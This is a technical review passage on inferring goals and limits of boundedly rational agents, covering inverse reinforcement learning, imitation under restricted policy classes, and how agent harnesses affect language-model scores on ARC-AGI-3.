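We can't tell from the recordings alone whether this correction is right, because a commuter with an ordinary Boltzmann policy and a real liking for the bus, worth 1.39 every day, would behave identically in the first city. We could distinguish a liking from a habit only by observing the commuter after the move, once they had had enough time to adapt.

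A high $\lambda$ can also make the commuter stop using an action. If $\lambda$ is above about 2.18, the commuter's best policy is to take the bus every day without checking the weather. The correction then fails, because the commuter never cycles. The ordinary Boltzmann observer would infer an unlimited dislike of cycling.

A cap on information is closely related to a penalty on its use. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) starts from an upper limit on the agent's processing and converts it into a penalty, much as the courier's risk limit acted like a penalty on risk. The cap and the penalty can give the same policy for a fixed set of rewards, but they differ when the size of the rewards changes. If all the commuter's rewards double, the probability of cycling on a day that favours it rises from 73% to 98% when the penalty per unit of information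 stays at 1, but remains at 73% when information is capped at the original amount.

Economists call the study of agents with costly information "rational inattention". The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Hoiles and colleagues for inferring such agents' rewards. The agent first chooses how accurately to perceive the state, weighing expected utility against the cost of the information, and then acts on what it perceives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents an attempt to recover both the agent's utility and its sensing costs from its actions, but notes that this inverse problem is ill-posed. In the commuter's case, for example, doubling both the rewards and the cost of information leaves every choice unchanged, so the observer needs other evidence of the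 size of one of them.

### Agents with false beliefs and changing preferences

Some researchers have built the limit into the behaviour model and inferred it together with the goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers agents that may have false beliefs and that discount the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward after a delay of $d$ is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. With $d$ in days, such an agent takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30.

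In one model, agents walk through a small neighbourhood looking for somewhere to eat. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that its preferences will change, so it heads for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a donut store, and stops there instead. A "sophisticated" agent predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

Suppose the naive agent starts 6 steps from the donut store, the café is 3 steps past the store, and the donuts are worth $D$ and the café meal $V$. The agent heads for the café at the start only if $V/10 > D/7$, and stops for donuts at the store's door only if $D > V/4$. An observer who sees the whole walk and knows the bias can conclude that the café meal is worth between 1.43 and 4 times as much as the donuts. Considering only the final choice would lead an observer to conclude that the agent prefers donuts.

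Evans and colleagues' program scores many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise by how well each explains the agent's route. In one test the agent chose the donut store on two of three occasions, yet the program gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. This is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the program does.

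In another experiment, 120 people who had twice seen the agent walk efficiently to the café rated temptation as the best explanation of its later detours. Other participants, who hadn't seen that history and didn't know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate, more often suggested that it didn't know about a closer store or preferred one branch to another. The program ranked the explanations similarly. But agreement with people doesn't prove that an inferred preference is correct, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

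*More Than Irrational* (2025) extends this approach to agents whose imperfect memory makes their beliefs inaccurate. Its inference method still assumes that both the agent and the observer know how the environment works, and according to the paper, its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

### Planners that stop early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that alternates between planning and acting. The agent stops each search for a plan early, after examining a random number of states (about 38 on average with their settings). It can therefore make mistakes it cannot undo, such as using its only key on the nearest door when it needed to collect two more keys first.

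Their observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent acts, the observer extends the plans and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the agent's movements. They compared this observer with one that assumes a Boltzmann policy. The Boltzmann observer has to solve the whole task for every possible goal before it starts, so they also tested a version that was given the recorded routes in advance and could concentrate its computation on the states along them.

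The table gives the share of cases in which the observer ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's route.

| Task | Limited planner | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.96 |
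| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94, 1.00 |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did badly in the three larger tasks largely because its calculations did not converge. When it was given the routes in advance, it was ahead of the limited-planner model in every task by the three-quarter point. The limited-planner model is therefore clearly faster, and in most tasks more accurate early on, but these results don't show that it is the better model of behaviour when computation is not a constraint.

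Comparing the observers with people gives stronger evidence. In a pilot study, eight people inferred the agent's goal on ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planner observer's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. One reason is that a Boltzmann policy makes an agent fairly likely to undo its last move by accident. When the agent turned back for a key, people changed their judgements about its goal, but the Boltzmann observer's estimate mostly did not change.

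The limited-planner observer also often identified the goals of agents that planned differently from its model. On routes from five human players, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the doors task and 73% in the blocks task. Its accuracy in the doors task fell to 53% for agents that gave up searching much sooner than it assumed.

More recent studies apply inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals by modelling how it plans, to physical tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered only short lists of goals, but *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) lets a robot infer open-ended goals, written as programs, by modelling a planner with limited rationality. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched agents move coloured blocks and inferred the agents' goals and actions. An inverse-planning model's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with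 theirs, a closer match than any alternative tested.

### Inferring how long an agent thinks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate both each agent's goal and how much computation it does. They object that in the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to discover. Suppose an agent walks to a distant prize when the path is obvious, but settles for a lesser one when the path is equally long and hidden in a maze. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, because the values of the two options haven't changed.

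In their model, agent $i$ draws a budget $\beta$ before each action and runs a planning algorithm for that long. The observer chooses the rewards and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable, summing over the budgets it cannot see:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_\beta p_i(\beta)\, \pi(a \mid s;\, R, \beta).$$

This would normally mean running the planner once for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using "anytime" algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they stop. A single run to the largest budget therefore also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

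| Task | Accuracy with inferred budgets | Accuracy of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | 44% | 20% |
| Colour a speaker means, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour a speaker means, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The large gain in the maze comes from artificial agents that Jacob and colleagues generated with their own model. The observer recovered these agents' budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers attribute its remaining errors entirely to the rewards it inferred. Even under these ideal conditions, the method therefore identified the agents' limits more accurately than their goals.

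With human data, the differences in accuracy are small, and in one comparison the Boltzmann model is more accurate. In chess, the observer also knew that the players wanted to win, so only their limits had to be inferred, and the comparison model was another form of search. The inferred budgets are more persuasive than the accuracy figures because they were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and in slower games, as we would expect if they measured how much the players were thinking.

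### Learning the bias from data

All these methods need somebody to specify the kind of limit in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues trained a neural-network planner that doesn't need this. They tested it on 12 simulated demonstrators in randomly generated grids. Of the six that chose the action that looked best to them, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were different kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these.

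The table gives the reward that a planner obtained by maximising the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Observer | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
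| Network trained to plan like a Boltzmann agent | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the agent's bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. When no rewards were known, learning had to start from an optimal planner, and without this step the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. This fits the theorem that behaviour alone cannot show which combination of planner and reward produced it.

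Shah and colleagues concluded that an exact planner matters more than learning the bias, based on results for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored about 10 points more. The exact planner also scored 87.5% to 98.9% with the five biased demonstrators without noise, despite assuming the wrong behaviour model. These demonstrators usually reached the most valuable square eventually, which was enough to reveal where it was. But the exact planner failed badly with some of the noisy ones, and its average was lower than either learning method's. So whether an accurate planner matters more than an accurate model of the bias depends on how noisy the demonstrator is.

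*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) continues this approach by learning the behaviour model from data. It justifies this partly by citing Skalse and Abate's theorems as showing that a wrong behaviour model almost always leads to a wrong reward. Their results broadly support this claim, except that the Boltzmann model tolerates some errors.

### When a bias helps the observer

A known limit made the blind agent's behaviour more informative in the corridor, and in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same for many simulated biases. They produced each bias by changing one part of Bellman's equation, such as the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In small random MDPs, they then measured how much probability an observer who knew the bias gave to the true reward. Every bias had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality, except the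 one that distorts the size of gains and losses.

They also simulated a driver joining a lane of traffic, with four possible reward functions and a planner that looked ahead 3, 5 or 7 steps. Before the observer saw any behaviour, its uncertainty about the reward function was $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Observer's remaining uncertainty | Similarity of inferred and true rewards |
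|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The driver that looked 7 steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever its reward was, so the observer learned almost nothing. With a shorter horizon, a driver that cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and any other driver merged. After watching the driver with the shortest horizon, the observer was about as uncertain as if it had narrowed four possibilities down to two. (The similarity figures come from a different inference method, which looks for a single best reward.)

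Noise in an agent's choices can help us infer its goals for the same reason. If action A is always better than action B by an unknown margin, a rational agent always chooses A, whatever the margin. A Boltzmann agent chooses A more often when the margin is larger, so we can estimate the margin from how often it chooses A.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for choices between two options. Suppose a doctor treats patients when the probability of disease is above 20%, because missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. An observer can learn about this threshold from the doctor's decisions about borderline patients, but not from decisions about patients who are certainly ill or certainly healthy.

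These benefits depend on the observer having a roughly correct model of the agent's behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, an observer that wrongly assumed a Boltzmann policy could make worse inferences than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted agent takes a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward cannot be worth much more. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough for an observer to do much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann policy. All these agents were simulated, so although the results show what a bias could reveal, they don't show how much observers can learn from real people.

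*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this work to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models using people's judgements of the models' responses. Its method adjusts the temperature to the bias in each response instead of assuming one temperature for all judgements.

An observer can also infer a limit that doesn't exist. Psychologists often fit people's choices with a Q-learning model that has separate learning rates for good and bad news, and conclude that people learn more from good news. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to a simulated Bayesian agent and found the same apparent bias, although the agent weighed all its evidence correctly.

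## When the imitator's policies are the restricted ones

In imitation learning, a learner watches an expert and tries to act like it, and the learner is often the one with limits. A humanoid robot that copies a person has different joints, and a self-driving car may not recognise the hand signals that a human driver responds to. Such a learner can't copy the expert everywhere, and which differences it should accept depends on what the expert was trying to achieve.

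### Imitation as a game

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe imitation as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a policy from its class $\Pi$. The adversary picks a reward function from a class $\mathcal{R}$, looking for the one under which the expert beats the learner by most:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \langle r,\, \nu^{\pi_E} - \nu^{\pi} \rangle.$$

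The expert's return minus the learner's equals the difference in their expected visits, weighted by the reward. The learner doesn't know the true reward, but if $\mathcal{R}$ contains it, the learner's real loss is at most the gap the adversary finds. When $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, the learner can copy it and close the gap. Otherwise a gap can remain, and which of the learner's mistakes go unpenalized depends on $\mathcal{R}$.

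Suppose the blind agent in the corridor has to imitate an agent that sees the states and plays right, left, right. If the adversary can penalise each step by up to 1 in any state, its best choice is a penalty of 1 in all three. The blind agent then minimises its number of steps by picking $p = 0.586$. If the adversary can penalise only steps in state 3, always going right is a perfect answer even though it never reaches the goal, because the agent moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 and never enters state 3.

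### Steering past an obstacle

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. To add numbers, suppose the car hits the obstacle if its steering is between −0.5 and 0.5, and leaves the road if its steering is below −1.5 or above 1.5. The expert aims at −1 or +1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and gets past safely 98.8% of the time. The learner's policy is a single Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, so it can choose only the mean.

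Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Here that policy's mean is the average of those actions, which is 0, so the learner drives at the obstacle and gets past 1.2% of the time. The Gaussian that is best for the true reward has a mean of −1 or +1, so it passes on one side and does as well as the expert. If the learner can also choose its standard deviation, cloning gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.02, and the learner still gets past only 48% of the time.

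Ke and colleagues trace the problem to how cloning measures the difference between two policies. Cloning minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a learner that rarely does something the expert does. The reverse divergence swaps the two policies, so it penalises a learner for doing things the expert rarely does.

| Divergence from the expert | Mean 0 | Mean +1 |
|---|---|---|
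| Forward | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| Reverse | 9.1 | 0.7 |

Minimising the reverse divergence makes the learner commit to one side. But neither divergence takes the reward into account, so this can also produce a policy that earns less than it could. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert whose actions are points scattered around (−2, 2), with a reward of 1 whenever the second coordinate is at least 0. A learner that must keep the mean of its first coordinate at 0 can still match the expert's second coordinate, and earns 0.977 on average. A learner that must use the same mean for both coordinates sets it to 0 and earns 0.5 on average, although it could earn almost 1 by raising that mean.

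In the game, the reward comes in through the adversary's choices. For the obstacle, the result depends heavily on what those are:

| Rewards the adversary can choose from | Learner's mean | Chance of getting past |
|---|---|---|
| More steering to the right, or more to the left | 0 | 1.2% |
| Getting past | −1 or +1 | 98.8% |
| Getting past, going left, or going right | about −0.5 or +0.5 | 49% |

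In the last row, a learner that commits to the right does 0.5 worse than the expert under a reward for going left. It lowers its largest gap to 0.494 by aiming at the edge of the obstacle, but it then crashes about half the time. Adding rewards that the expert doesn't care about has therefore made the imitation much worse.

Swamy and colleagues assume a convex policy class, but the set of single Gaussians is not convex. If this learner could toss a coin to choose between two Gaussians, it could copy the expert exactly.

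### Why demonstrations are not enough

Behaviour cloning ignores the consequences of errors. In the corridor, the expert plays right in two of the three states, so a blind clone plays right with probability 2/3. It takes 12 steps on average, only slightly more than the 11.66 of the best blind policy. Suppose, however, that a wrong move carries a penalty of 100 in state 2 and 1 in the other states. The clone doesn't change, because the demonstrations are the same. Its expected penalty is 302.5, compared with 135.6 for the best blind policy, which now plays right with probability $p = 0.148$.

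Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that a restricted learner has to interact with its environment because it can't avoid every mistake and needs to find out which ones lead to more. Suppose a learner strays from the expert's path with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps and can never get back. If we checked its actions only on the expert's path, we would expect 0.1 mistakes per run, but it spends about 5 steps per run off the path on average. Swamy and colleagues prove that when a learner only matches actions in the expert's states, its loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. In the game above, where the learner sees the results of its own actions, the loss from a given error per step grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

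Through practice, the learner can find out where its mistakes lead, but not how bad it is to end up there. The expert never makes the wrong move in state 2, so the learner can't discover the penalty of 100 from the demonstrations or from practice, and has to get that information from the reward class.

Interaction can also take far too long. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that needs few demonstrations but compares every pair of policies in the class, which is infeasible for neural networks. They also cite a lower bound for problems with $H$ steps and a class of up to $2^H$ policies. To get within 1/4 of the best return, a learner may need a number of queries proportional to the size of the class, even if the expert will state the value of any action on request. For 30 steps, the class can contain over a billion policies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise concludes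 that access to such an expert gives no better statistical guarantee when the expert's policy lies outside the learner's class.

### Policy completeness in imitation

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues get around the lower bound by assuming some structure. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a) = Q_r^\pi(s,a) - V_r^\pi(s)$ be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than following $\pi$ when the reward is $r$. Their policy completeness error is

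$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, r \in \mathcal{R}} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\!\left[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\right] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E,\, a \sim \pi'}\!\left[A_r^\pi(s,a)\right] \right\},$$

where $\rho_E$ is the distribution of states the expert visits. The first term is the improvement available to an agent that can choose any action in each state, and the second is the improvement available within the class. The error is zero if the class is closed under policy improvement for every reward in $\mathcal{R}$, and it can be small even if the learner cannot copy the expert's actions.

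With unlimited demonstrations, their algorithm's average loss after $n$ updates of the reward is at most about

$$H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

More practice reduces $\epsilon$, the error in optimising the policy, and more updates shrink the last term, but the first term remains. It is proportional to $H$ if $\epsilon_\Pi$ does not grow with $H$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon_\Pi$ is below 1. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also point out that their condition does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which matters in problems like walking along a cliff.

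### Where the learner should practise

Efficient algorithms start the learner's practice runs in states taken from the expert's demonstrations, so that the learner doesn't have to search the whole environment. This can backfire when the learner is restricted, and the corridor is an extreme case.

Suppose the blind agent knows that each step gives a reward of $-1$, and it adjusts $p$ in small steps, judging each change on the states the expert visits. The expert visits each state once, so the three states get equal weight. Playing right once instead of left saves $N_1 - N_2$ steps in state 1, $N_3 - N_1$ in state 2 and $N_2$ in state 3. These add up to $N_3$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the agent keeps raising $p$ until it always plays right and never reaches the goal. If it practises instead on the states that the best blind policy visits, it settles on that policy.

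| Practice states | Learner settles on | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's | $p = 1$ | never arrives |
| Half from each | $p = 0.793$ | 14.7 |
| The best blind policy's | $p = 0.586$ | 11.66 |

The expert spends a third of its steps in state 3, where playing right is most useful, but the best blind policy spends only 15% of its steps there. (In theory, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' algorithm trains a separate policy for each time step, which would let the blind agent count its way out. In their experiments they use standard methods that train one policy for all steps.)

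Their own analysis also favours practising in the states that the best policy in the learner's class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest adding states from other data, such as imperfect runs by a robot with the same body. How much this helps depends on whether the data cover the states that policy visits.

One test of practising on reachable states used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert had learned to reach the goal through a top corridor, but this was blocked for the learner, which had to take the bottom route. Among the interactive learners, only the one that practised on states from the bottom route solved the maze. All of them used an adversary that was given only the robot's horizontal position, since otherwise it would have penalised them for taking a different route from the expert. Practising on reachable states also sped up learning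 in a milder test, where the learner's runs ended after 50 steps. When the learner's limbs and joint ranges differed from the expert's, it learned faster this way than by always starting from the usual starting state.

In these tests, the extra data came from an optimal policy for the learner's own maze or body. The results confirm that good practice states help, but a designer who already had such a policy would have little need to imitate the expert.

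### Demonstrations that the learner cannot use

Zhang and colleagues show that demonstrations can fail a restricted learner even when there is only one decision, so that mistakes have no time to build up. They study language models that learn from a stronger model's answers. Suppose the expert nearly always gives a correct answer that the student cannot produce, and gives the correct answer that the student could learn only once in $C$ times. In the worst case, any method that learns from $N$ demonstrations alone has a loss of at least about

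$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}.$$

If $C$ is 1,000, most of the first thousand demonstrations don't help the student. The student can instead write its own answers and have the expert score each one by how likely the expert would be to give it. This works if the scores follow the reward, or differ from it only in ways the student cannot act on. For example, an expert's preference for short solutions does no harm if the student needs long ones to get anything right.

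In their experiments, students that copied an expert trained from their own base model matched its performance on number puzzles and maths problems, and scoring the students' own answers did not improve them further. Students that copied a much stronger model fell well short of it. This fits the theory, but the first expert's answers were probably also closer to what the students already wrote, so the policy class may not be the only reason for the gap. Results also depended on which expert gave the scores. Learning from the scores of one 7-billion-parameter model raised a student's average on competition problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while learning from those of another model of the same size raised it only to 27.1%.

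### When a shorter horizon helps

An observer can also benefit from restricting the policies it considers. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies an observer that infers a reward from a few demonstrations and then plans with it. The expert's discount factor is $\gamma_0$, but the observer may use a lower one, $\hat\gamma$, which shortens its planning horizon.

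Suppose one action pays 1 immediately and another leads, five steps later, to an unknown reward of up to 10. With $\hat\gamma = 0.5$, the later reward is worth at most $10 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.31$, so no candidate reward makes waiting the better choice. With $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth up to 5.9, so some candidate rewards make waiting better. A shorter horizon therefore leaves fewer policies to choose from, and fewer ways to fit noise in a small sample.

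Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} + \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrated actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward. The first term comes from limited data and grows with $\hat\gamma$. The second comes from planning over too short a horizon and shrinks as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$.

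They also prove that $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ never decreases as $\hat\gamma$ increases. They state that it equals 1 when $\hat\gamma = 0$, which is true only if all candidate rewards agree on the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. In an environment they construct, $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ reaches at least $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^{|\mathcal{S}|-1}$ as $\hat\gamma$ approaches 1.

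This doesn't show a steady increase in between. If a policy is optimal with values $V(s)$ under a discount factor $\gamma$, adding $(\gamma/\gamma' - 1)V(s)$ to the reward of every action in each state $s$ makes it optimal under any other positive $\gamma'$. The action with the highest immediate reward stays the same, and the observer can rescale the rewards to fit under any cap. So when rewards can vary freely, the number of policies is the same for every positive discount factor. A shorter horizon reduces that number only if something else limits the rewards, as in the example, where the later reward is at most ten times the immediate one. Practical algorithms often limit rewards, for example by building them from a few features.

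The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid, with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, and counted the states in which the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. With little data, the errors usually fell as $\hat\gamma$ rose, then climbed sharply as it rose further. An observer can find a good value by holding back a fifth of the demonstrations and checking which $\hat\gamma$ predicts them best. This method did almost as well as choosing $\hat\gamma$ with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than using the true 0.99.

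These results measure how well the observer copies the expert in the same environment. They don't show that it has found the right reward. It may not have, since Skalse and Abate prove that an observer that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour.

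## Telling inability from lack of a goal in language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model that chooses actions and software that connects the model to a task. This software, usually called a harness, describes the situation to the model in text, carries out the action the model writes, and returns the result. When an agent does badly, it may have been unable to do better, or it may not have been pursuing the goal in its instructions. Developers need to know which, because better tools help only in the first case.

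### What limits the agent's policies

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one) based on its training and the text in its context. It therefore assigns the same probabilities in any two situations that produce the same text. Long tasks cause this kind of state aliasing because a context has a maximum length. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. If two runs differed only in the deleted messages, the model then received the same text in both.

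Computation per token is limited too, because every token passes through the same fixed number of layers. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, as reasoning models do in private text before they act. If the harness deletes that text, the model has to redo the reasoning at its next move.

Tools and stored notes extend what an agent can do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a test in which the model could run code. In a maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize does not normally allow code tools, and a model without them has to do such searches in text.

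The policy class therefore depends on both the model and the harness. An observer who knows which model is acting, but not what the harness keeps or deletes, doesn't know what the agent could have done.

### One model, two harnesses

The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the agent has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the ratio of the number of actions a good human player needed to the number the agent used, squared and capped at 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

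ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
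|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35.9 points at every setting. ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of a point or two in the last column mean little. The higher-scoring harness was also cheaper. At maximum effort, its run cost \$17,332, compared with \$26,098 for the Standard harness.

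With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is harder to explain. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason in private writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, and Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. An observer who assumed that Sol could remember its plans might have concluded that it didn't care about finishing. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compressed old context, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

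These comparisons don't show that the Standard harness makes a high score impossible. ARC Prize points out that the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and a model could in principle write everything important in its notes. The harness may therefore allow a much better policy than the one Astra follows. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so they may never have learned to take notes that can replace it. If so, part of the gap comes from Astra's training rather than from the harness's limits.

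The score also isn't a direct measure of how well the agent pursues its own goal. According to OpenAI, the models are not told how ARC Prize scores them. A model whose only goal is to finish each level has no reason to save actions, and could complete every level at half the human's efficiency and score 25%. With the Provider Adapter harness, however, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

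A harness can make a model look more or less able. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model a score of 30.16%. NVIDIA reported that the same model scored 100% on the 25 public games inside NVIDIA's own agent system, which adds long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA warns that comparing the two scores doesn't show how much its system contributed, because the reasoning settings and much else differed. The public games are harder than the ones ARC Prize uses for its official scores, so easier games don't explain NVIDIA's higher score, but developers can study the public games in advance.

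A harness can account for much of a model's score on a game if the harness's designers knew the game in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game its designers knew, but 0% with the same harness on a game they didn't know. The article says François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

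Comparisons between models should also account for the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

### Measuring goal-directedness given ability

Changing the harness can reveal a limit, but it doesn't show whether an agent uses the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent with the best policy at its own level of ability. Let $\Pi_c$ be the set of policies with capability level $c$, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy that acts at random. Their measure of goal-directedness is

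$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} J(\pi') - J(\pi_0)}.$$

An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The score is relative to the best policy the agent's abilities allow, so an agent can score 1 on a task it does badly.

Nobody can list the policies in $\Pi_c$, so Everitt and colleagues estimate how well the best one would do from the agent's performance on parts of the task. In one task, the agent gets three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. Everitt and colleagues separately test how accurately the agent estimates the height of a single block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors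 of the same size on every block and picks the two that seem tallest.

With three blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the tallest pair 16.25 cm. Suppose an agent with the errors seen in the subtask could average 16.2 cm, but the agent's towers average 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is then $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. Perfect choice beats random choice by only 1.25 cm here, and by 2.5 cm with five blocks, so a small mistake in estimating the agent's ability can change the score considerably.

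In the other tasks, the agent had to:

- divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, given the height of each block;
- build the towers as well, while the environment sometimes replaced its actions with random ones or inserted passages from Wikipedia;
- do all this without being given the heights.

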